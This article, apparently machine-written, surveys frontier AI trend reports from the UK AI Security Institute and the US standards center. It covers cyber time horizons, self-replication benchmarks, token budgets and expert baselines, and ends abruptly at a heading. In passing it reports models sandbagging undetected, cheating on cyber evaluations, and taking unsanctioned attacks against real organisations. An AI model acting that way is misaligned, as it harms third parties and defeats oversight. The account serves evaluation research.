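# Frontier AI trend reports published by national AI security institutes

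## What the reports are and which institutes write them

Frontier AI trend reports combine a government institute's tests of many advanced AI models to show how fast the models' abilities, and the protections around them, are changing. The fullest example is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government. The government published it on 18 December 2025. AISI had studied more than 30 systems since November 2023, and the report covers large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) released between 2022 and October 2025.

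AISI sorts its tests into six domains. The cyber tests measure skills such as finding vulnerabilities in code, and the chemistry and biology tests measure scientific knowledge and the ability to plan and troubleshoot laboratory work. The autonomy tests check whether a model can do simplified AI research, or simplified steps towards copying itself, without human help. "Loss of control" covers abilities that could help a model evade human oversight, and overlaps with autonomy because it also includes self-replication. The safeguards tests measure how hard it is to defeat companies' protections against misuse. Societal impacts include political persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and the use of AI agents in finance. A separate chapter compares freely available models with proprietary ones, mostly using data from outside AISI.

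AISI wrote that the report "should not be read as a forecast" and that it was meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. The charts therefore don't name companies. Readers can learn that a model first completed an expert-level cyber task in 2025, but not which company made it, and outsiders cannot check individual data points against the developers' own figures. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, added that the report makes no policy recommendations and does not assess real-world risks. The press release is less precise than the report in places. For example, it describes the expert-level task as requiring "up to 10 years" of experience, while AISI's definition of an expert starts at ten years.

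### How a trend report differs from other publications

A model evaluation is a structured test of what one model can do, or of how well its developer has protected it. A trend report needs many such tests, with results that can be compared across models and dates. AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at each task, averaged the success rates and plotted the scores against the models' release dates. Many of its charts include a "step line" that tracks the best score so far. The line rises when a newly tested model beats the record and otherwise stays flat, so it doesn't show how the typical model performs.

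Trend reports show how AI capabilities change over time. For example, in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. An evaluation of a single model in 2025 could have produced only the later figure.

Trend reports are also easy to confuse with literature reviews, partly because AISI houses the secretariat of a well-known one, the International AI Safety Report (2026). The UK government commissioned that report, a synthesis of existing evidence by more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI's trend report is based mainly on the institute's own experiments, and AISI cautions against treating it as a comprehensive survey of other people's research.

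The distinction between a trend and a forecast is less clear, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked beyond the models it had tested. It said that progress could plausibly lead in the coming years to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. In a companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI staff wrote that the trends might not continue but that "we must take seriously the possibility that they will."

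The warning against extrapolation proved sound within months, because extending the December trend into 2026 would have underestimated progress. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. It presented this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace could be faster. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and two newer models then exceeded that trend.

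### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. Models lose this status quickly, and OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model in March 2023, would not count as one now. The early part of a trend line still has to use models from that period.

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during its training and later revision. A company might, for example, let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test a checkpoint from before the public release, or one with different safeguards from the public version, so the results may not hold for the product that customers use. AISI plotted models by their initial release date, although for some models from before 2025 it had tested a later checkpoint. If the later checkpoint was better, the early part of the curve is too high and progress after it looks slower than it was.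 AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate the pace of improvement for this reason.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. On its own, a language model only returns text. A simple scaffold might connect it to a command line. The model writes a command, the software runs it and feeds back the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. People usually call the model and scaffold together an agent.

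Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance, and much of it involves improving the scaffold. AISI's staff spent two weeks on this for one leading model, changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way the agent organised long tasks. The score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the underlying model. A test score therefore partly measures the testers' work. AISI often cannot fine-tune models, meaning train them further on specialised material, and it does not give them the maximum possible computing power during tests. It accepts that its results may fall short of what a determined attacker could achieve.

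An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as recent examples on its home page. Users can run such a model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and keep it even if the developer later decides to withdraw it. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data. AISI distinguishes the two in the trend report's glossary but often uses "open-source" more loosely in the text.

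### The UK institute

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher when he joined the government in June 2023. The government established AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park that month, leading AI companies and 11 countries agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. DSIT (2026), in its annual report for the year to March 2026, put the technical staff at over 100.

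AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It is a directorate of DSIT, a government ministry. DSIT names two of its parts as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, but not AISI. AISI's scientists may well reach their results without interference, but they lack the formal independence from ministers that a statistics regulator, for example, has.

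The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), also described a clearer and more focused remit. In practice the remit stayed fairly broad. The trend report, published ten months after the renaming, still included a survey of how many people use chatbots for emotional support.

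AISI is also well funded for such a body. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* sets aside £240 million for it in research allocations over the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

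### The US center

The American institute also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It was set up under an executive order by President Joe Biden, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its original job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its role changed too, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Lutnick wanted the center to strengthen American competitiveness and guard against foreign threats. He told it to help companies develop voluntary security standards, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security,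 and examine foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour. That last task has no clear counterpart in the UK institute's published mission, and it gives the US center more reason to compare American models with their rivals by name.

In autumn 2026 the center took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) still called it CAISI in August, but by 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had used the new name. The likely reason for the change is a September 2026 executive order in which President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* cites the same order as background to a renaming at the Pentagon.

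The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* of November 2026. That ratio implies roughly $80 million for AISI, broadly in line with an average of £60 million. The gap matters for trend reports in particular because they require maintaining the same tests for years and running them on new models.

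### Testing without regulatory power

Neither institute is a regulator. A regulator can typically demand information, set binding rules and punish companies that break them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power. AISI staff also wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

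The US center, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. Other parts of its parent department, the Commerce Department, have stronger powers. In June 2026 the department imposed export restrictions that affected the AI company Anthropic, the Financial Express reported.

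The institutes act by telling people what they find. They can report a weakness to the developer and hope for a fix, brief ministers and security agencies, who may have powers of their own, or publish their findings. For most of AISI's first two years, publication was the least developed of these channels.

### From private results to public trends

AISI's early publications were mainly progress reports about the institute itself, including its hiring and partnerships. It first published test results in May 2024, alongside the fourth of these reports. The month before, it had tested several publicly available models on cyber skills, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour as a baseline exercise. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, could defeat the models' safeguards. All four areas are still domains in the trend report,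 though autonomous systems are now called autonomy skills. Because the exercise covered only one month, readers could not tell from it whether safeguards were getting better or worse.

The institute next published detailed studies of single models. In November 2024 it and the US AI Safety Institute released a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December 2024 they released one of OpenAI's o1. Both were pre-deployment tests, done before the public could use the models. These studies named the model and the developer. The later trend report withholds those names but presents two years of results on a common scale.

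AISI explained why it published the report in its 5 key findings post. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its testing had revealed an "extraordinary pace of development", and it believed the public needed accessible data to navigate the changes ahead. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also cites transparency, public trust and a wish to highlight AISI's "world-leading technical work". The report therefore also advertised the institute, which is worth remembering when reading its headlines, although the appendix openly describes the limits of the tests. According to the factsheet, the government would use the findings to inform policy and guide its work with developers. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions.

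The US center, CAISI, has published evaluations of individual models but no equivalent trend report across several domains. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Most of that work is not public, and the center has since stopped publishing its evaluations, according to the Associated Press. Outsiders who want a US trend line have to assemble one from the evaluations that were published.

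## Automated tests of cyber and autonomous skills

The trend lines for cyber and autonomous skills come from automated tests, which a computer can run and mark without a human judge. A common format in cyber security is the capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, behind a security weakness, and a model solves the task by finding and submitting the flag. AISI has a suite of these self-contained tasks, which it calls "narrow", and also runs longer exercises on simulated computer networks. Marking is fast and consistent, so AISI can give the same tasks to every new model.

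### From repeated attempts to a trend line

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The AI Security Institute therefore gives a model ten attempts at each task and scores it by its average success rate across tasks.

Suppose a suite has five tasks and that, in ten attempts at each, Model B solves them 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0 times. The success rates are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and their mean is 0.5, or 50%. AISI also calculates a standard error, which indicates how far this score might be from the model's true average on tasks of the same kind. It is the standard deviation of the success rates (a measure of their spread) divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here that is 0.41 / √5, or about 0.18. A chart would show Model B at 50%, with an error bar from 32% to 68%.

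The formula uses the number of tasks but not the number of attempts, so running each task 100 times would barely shrink the bar. A suite of 20 tasks with the same spread would halve it to about 9 points on either side. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If several tasks depend on the same skill, a model that fails one will probably fail the others, and the true uncertainty is larger than the bar shows. Even if the tasks are independent, a bar of one standard error contains the true average only about two times in three.

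The final step is to draw a line showing the best score so far. Suppose Model A, released in January 2024, scored 20%, Model B (June) scored 50%, Model C (October) scored 40%, and Model D (March 2025) scored 65%. The line runs 20, 50, 50, 65. Model C doesn't change it, and neither would twenty more models that scored 40%. This is reasonable for tracking what the most capable model can do, but it doesn't show how widely the ability has spread.

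A best-so-far line also favours lucky scores. The line can't fall, so a model that scores well by chance holds the record until another model beats it. Testing more models in a year makes a lucky record more likely. With error bars as wide as those in the example, Model B's lead over Model C might be only luck.

Plotting models by release date can hide improvement between checkpoints of the same model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested two checkpoints of it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Both checkpoints would be plotted at the same release date, so the chart could not show this improvement as progress over time.

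### What the 2025 tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In its glossary, AISI defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience, but its summary of the milestones gives less than one year. On apprentice-level tasks, the best models' average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025.

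AISI's published average success rates don't show how reliably a model solves each task, although its researchers later began to measure reliability separately. A model that averages 50% might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it might solve every task on half its attempts. The second kind would be much more useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, give a 97% chance of at least one success.

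In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, though solving a single task would have been enough to reach that milestone. In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which described a series of progressively harder tests going back to 2023. According to a summary of that evaluation on the AppSec Adventures blog, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

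The autonomy tests covered ordinary software work as well as more worrying abilities. Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. AISI calls these tasks well-scoped, meaning that the goal was clear from the start. Much professional software work starts with vague or disputed requirements, so this success rate does not mean that a model could do 40% of a programmer's job.

AISI tests for self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, and reports a trend for 11 of them. They span four stages: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across the 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

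AISI nevertheless considers current models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tests simplify the real actions, which a model would have to perform in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The top five models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and maintain access. A single average therefore overstates how close they are to completing the whole process.

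All of these scores accurately measure models' abilities only if the models try their best. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported that one of the company's models could underperform undetected when instructed to.

### How time horizons work

Success rates become less useful as models improve, because a score can't rise above 100%. Time horizons avoid this problem by measuring the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. AISI took the method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and used it on its own narrow cyber suite.

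AISI assigns each task the time a cyber expert would need to complete it. It has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and compares the model's success rates with these times.

Models usually succeed more often on shorter tasks. To summarise the pattern, analysts fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. They measure task length on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from five to ten minutes counts as much as the step from five to ten hours. One way to write the curve is

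P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines.

As an invented example, suppose a model's 50% time horizon, h, is 60 minutes and the slope, b, is 1. The model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 33% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes, but would be 30 minutes if b were 2. The gap between the two horizons depends on how quickly the model's reliability declines as tasks get longer, so a headline that leaves out the success rate could be wrong by a factor of several.

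The horizon is the time a task takes human experts, not the time the model spends on it. AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, though the model might need more or less time. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in AISI's suite, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

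AISI estimates the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models, plotted against their release dates. The doubling time is the number of months this curve takes to double. A doubling time of d months means that horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year, which is about 2.8 for eight months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach 8 hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

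Errors in the estimated human times affect the time horizons and the doubling time differently. If experts overestimated every task by half, all horizons would be too long by the same proportion and the doubling time would stay the same. If they overestimated only the longest tasks, progress would look faster than it was, because those tasks mainly affect the scores of the newest models.

The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI models' 50% horizon for cyber tasks (the length, in human working time, of tasks they complete with 50% success) had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The report's eight-month doubling time implies that the horizon grew roughly 11 to 13 times over that period, so it was probably nearer five minutes than ten at the start.

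### The scaffold experiment

AISI measured the gain of nearly 10 percentage points from its two weeks of elicitation by comparing two scaffolds on the same model. It gave the agent with the improved scaffold 15 attempts per task and the agent with the previous best scaffold 10, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of how much computing power the model uses.

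Better scaffolds also make an agent cheaper to run. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens its unoptimised scaffold used. An attacker with a better scaffold could therefore get the same results for roughly one-eighth of the computing cost.

The 10-point gain may not fully carry over to new tasks. The main text reports it on a "development set", but the chart's caption says that staff tuned on a separate set of development tasks. If they tuned and measured on the same tasks, part of the gain might come from solutions tailored to those tasks.

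AISI warns that it may underestimate what models can do. This is clearly right about individual scores, but the effect on the trend is less certain. If better scaffolds increased every model's time horizon by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change. Evidence from software engineering suggests that the benefit changes over time. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the strongest model in a basic scaffold, but the difference later shrank. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, their designers had not yet caught up with the newest models, or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

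Other faults in automated testing can make scores too low or too high. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faulty use of tools. A model that refuses a task, or whose tools break, scores zero even if it has the necessary skill. Cheating can make scores too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually means reaching the answer by a route the test's designers did not intend, and a program that checks only the final answer will count it as a success.

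### The cyber trend in 2026

AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, published in May, used the 80% horizon and covered models since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer. The old estimate of eight months, which AISI says was the same for 50% and 80% horizons, came with a chart that went back to early 2023. The new figure is a better guide to the recent pace, but the two figures describe different periods, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from leaving out the slower early years.

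Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. To check whether its estimate from before these models depended on any one result, AISI recalculated it leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks, which overlap with cyber skills but are broader.

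| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | from early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | from late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| The same, without any one model | from late 2024 | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 7.6 to 5.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | from late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
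| METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | from late 2024 | 4.0 months | 8.0 times |

Agreement with METR's results is the strongest support for a doubling time of four to five months, because a flaw in AISI's own tasks could not explain that agreement. But the two sets of results are not fully independent, since they share a method and include many of the same leading models.

It is harder to tell whether the newest models broke the trend, because AISI's tasks had become too short for them. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without failures to show where a model's ability declines, a logistic curve can show that its horizon is at least several hours but cannot set a firm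 upper limit.

AISI estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the existing tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon each time. The spread of results over 1,000 rounds forms the error band, which extends very far upwards for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But bootstrapping cannot correct for missing types of task. If the six long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI models, every random sample will share that bias. AISI also has only a few human timings for these six tasks.

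The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the cyber abilities of current models follow a longstanding trend and are not an unexpected jump. Others accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The comparison counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was unique, but it does not show that progress stayed on trend. If anything, a result above AISI's trend line is harder to dismiss as a fluke when models from two companies achieve it in the same spring.

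### How token limits change the trend

AISI's doubling times depend on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit makes models comparable and keeps the test hard enough to produce failures. AISI wrote in May that without it, success rates were so high that time horizons could not be calculated. Such limits used to make little difference. AISI and the security company Irregular explained in March 2026 that many earlier models soon got stuck, so a larger token budget mostly added cost. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

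*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models could submit several answers and received feedback on whether each was correct. The researchers recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first succeeded, so they could calculate its score at any smaller budget without rerunning the test.

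All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for improvement was low. The researchers counted any growth of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. A model could meet this threshold with a gain of 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens, or two extra successes in 355 attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, reports the more informative result that around 8% of the tasks remained unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, four times the limit used for the published doubling times.

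McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways newer models might improve: solving more tasks, solving the same tasks more consistently, and using fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of its five attempts, to exclude a single lucky success. On the cyber tasks, newer models improved in all three respects, and the gains in reach and consistency were largest on the hardest tasks. However, AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

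A fixed token limit can lower estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the estimates for leading models depend on those tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% horizon grew from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the estimate for the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

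With the larger budget, the trend line for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. This is an illustration, not a new official figure, because AISI fitted its comparison to a shorter period than the 4.7-month estimate.

The 14-hour estimate needs caution because it is longer than the longest task in the suite, as AISI described the suite in May, and so depends on extending the curve beyond the data. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves when there are few observations. This can produce an estimate where an ordinary fit would fail, but the estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The finding that bigger budgets lengthen horizons is well supported, but the exact length at the frontier is much less certain.

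More tokens do not help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Many cyber tasks allow this, because an attempt to break into a system visibly succeeds or fails.

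The right token budget depends on what the test is meant to measure. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that large budgets indicate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, while small budgets indicate what people with little money could do. The second group can do more as tokens become cheaper. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attacker has to combine skills that narrow tasks test separately. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must work through over many steps. In its December 2025 report, AISI presented results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the three, but success rates on the other two remained low, and AISI concluded that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage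 attacks.

That conclusion was soon out of date. "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a corporate network, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the AppSec Adventures summary, it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

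The difference between the two checkpoints on The Last Ones could be luck, since 6 and 3 successes in ten attempts have standard errors of about 15 and 14 percentage points. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results is larger, but AISI used different ranges and allowed up to 100 million tokens in the 2026 tests. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so the lower limits common in earlier testing would have hidden this ability.

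The ranges are easier than real targets because the networks are small and undefended, and the model begins with access to them. No security team watches for unusual activity or shuts down compromised machines. AISI therefore cannot say how the results would apply to a well-defended company, and it is building new ranges with active defences.

A model can also rank differently on narrow tasks than on ranges. In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Time horizons, which AISI calculates from narrow tasks alone, may therefore overstate how well some models would handle a long attack.

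### GPT-6 Astra

By 26 October 2026, AISI's blog listed no post announcing a newer doubling time. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but the published test measured how often the model oversteps its instructions rather than what it can do, so it can't add a point to the time-horizon chart. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared components that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. In an earlier incident during its own testing, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge.

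The public evidence on Astra's abilities comes mainly from OpenAI and an outside laboratory. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it considers Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included material from the test, so it also built an internal version covering June to August 2026. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, but it also had to restrict the model because of it, which makes boasting a less likely explanation.

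Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) supports the claim of a sharp increase, with limits. The company reported that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But its evasion score barely changed from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (52% against 51%), and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

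## Comparisons with human experts and studies with participants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) involves people in its research on chemistry, biology and social effects because a computer can't judge advice about a failed experiment, or tell whether a chatbot has changed someone's mind, as easily as it can check whether a model has captured a flag. Experts answer the same questions as the models, and their scores serve as a baseline. Models also write laboratory instructions, which AISI grades for feasibility. In other studies, volunteers attempt a task with or without AI help, or members of the public answer surveys and talk to chatbots. AISI can repeat the questions and writing tasks on every new model, so those results form trend lines. Studies with participants can take months and usually cover only the models available at the time.

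### Questions with an expert baseline

AISI developed two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. People with PhDs in relevant subjects, or equivalent professional experience, set the expert baseline. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, because AISI made the questions difficult on purpose.

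According to the report's executive summary, models now exceed the expert baseline by "up to 60%". The chart in the PDF version shows that this is a relative difference, because the AI Security Institute set the expert score at 1.0 and plotted the models as multiples of it. Experts scored 38% in biology, so the best model scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%) and still missed about two-fifths of the marks. A lead of 60 percentage points would have put it at 98%.

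In 2022 the models scored 40% below the biology baseline, which implies a score of about 23%. They passed the biology baseline in early 2024 and the chemistry baseline in the third quarter of that year.

Scores relative to the expert baseline are harder to compare between biology and chemistry because experts scored lower in biology. A perfect score would be 2.6 times the baseline in biology and 2.1 times in chemistry. A gain of ten percentage points raises the relative score by 0.26 in biology and 0.21 in chemistry. Part of the models' larger lead in biology may therefore come from the lower expert score.

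The baseline also depends on who the experts were and the conditions they worked under. AISI's example of an equivalent professional is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory technique. The trend report doesn't give the number of experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave their experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use any resource except AI or colleagues. A longer time limit might have produced a higher baseline.

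An average also doesn't show how many experts a model can beat. On a separate virology test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). This is more informative than a lead over the average expert, who may have been answering questions outside their field.

AISI reports a separate trend for troubleshooting questions, which describe common problems in experimental work. The expert baselines were 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model AISI tested could do so. The best score was almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, which gives a score of roughly 83%. The 90% must be a relative increase, because adding 90 percentage points to the baseline would give more than 100%.

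These questions already describe the problem. In a laboratory, a beginner first has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details matter. AISI's image-based questions are closer to this situation because they combine a photograph with text phrased as a novice might phrase it. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks, and AISI ran each task 20 times per model. Models gave much worse advice than a PhD student until mid-2025, when they first outperformed the experts. However, the question writers had chosen relevant photographs, which a real beginner might not do.

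### Who marks the answers

Open-ended answers rarely match an answer key exactly, so AISI uses a set of language models to grade answers to the troubleshooting questions. AISI says that validating these graders is a significant focus of its work on methods.

A grader could be too generous to long, fluent answers, which would favour models over experts writing in a hurry. A constant bias would raise all the models' scores but have little effect on their rate of improvement. But if newer models wrote more in the style graders prefer, progress would look faster than it was. Human specialists could test for this by marking a sample of answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

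A model that answers questions well may also still fail to finish a piece of work. AISI gave models web search and specialist software and asked them to do part of a biological design task on a computer. Given high-level instructions, the models could find the necessary information but struggled to combine it into a complete design. AISI still thinks AI help might cut this kind of work from weeks to days.

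### Graded laboratory protocols

AISI asked models to write three laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions), one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, and had an AI judge score their feasibility from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI says models can do in seconds what takes a human expert several hours.

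Writing a protocol tests planning better than answering a short question, because the steps have to fit together. But the score measures the quality of the document, and a protocol that looks complete can still fail in practice. AISI therefore tested selected protocols in a real laboratory. The executive summary omits the word "select" and says more broadly that the protocols have since proved feasible.

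The laboratory check shows that a high-scoring protocol can work. It is weaker evidence about how often high scores lead to success, because AISI doesn't say in the trend report how many protocols it tried or how it chose them. A convincing check would also test whether low-scoring protocols fail. Who carried out the work matters too, because an experienced scientist can almost unthinkingly correct a vague instruction that might lead a beginner to make a mistake.

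### Why odds are not probabilities

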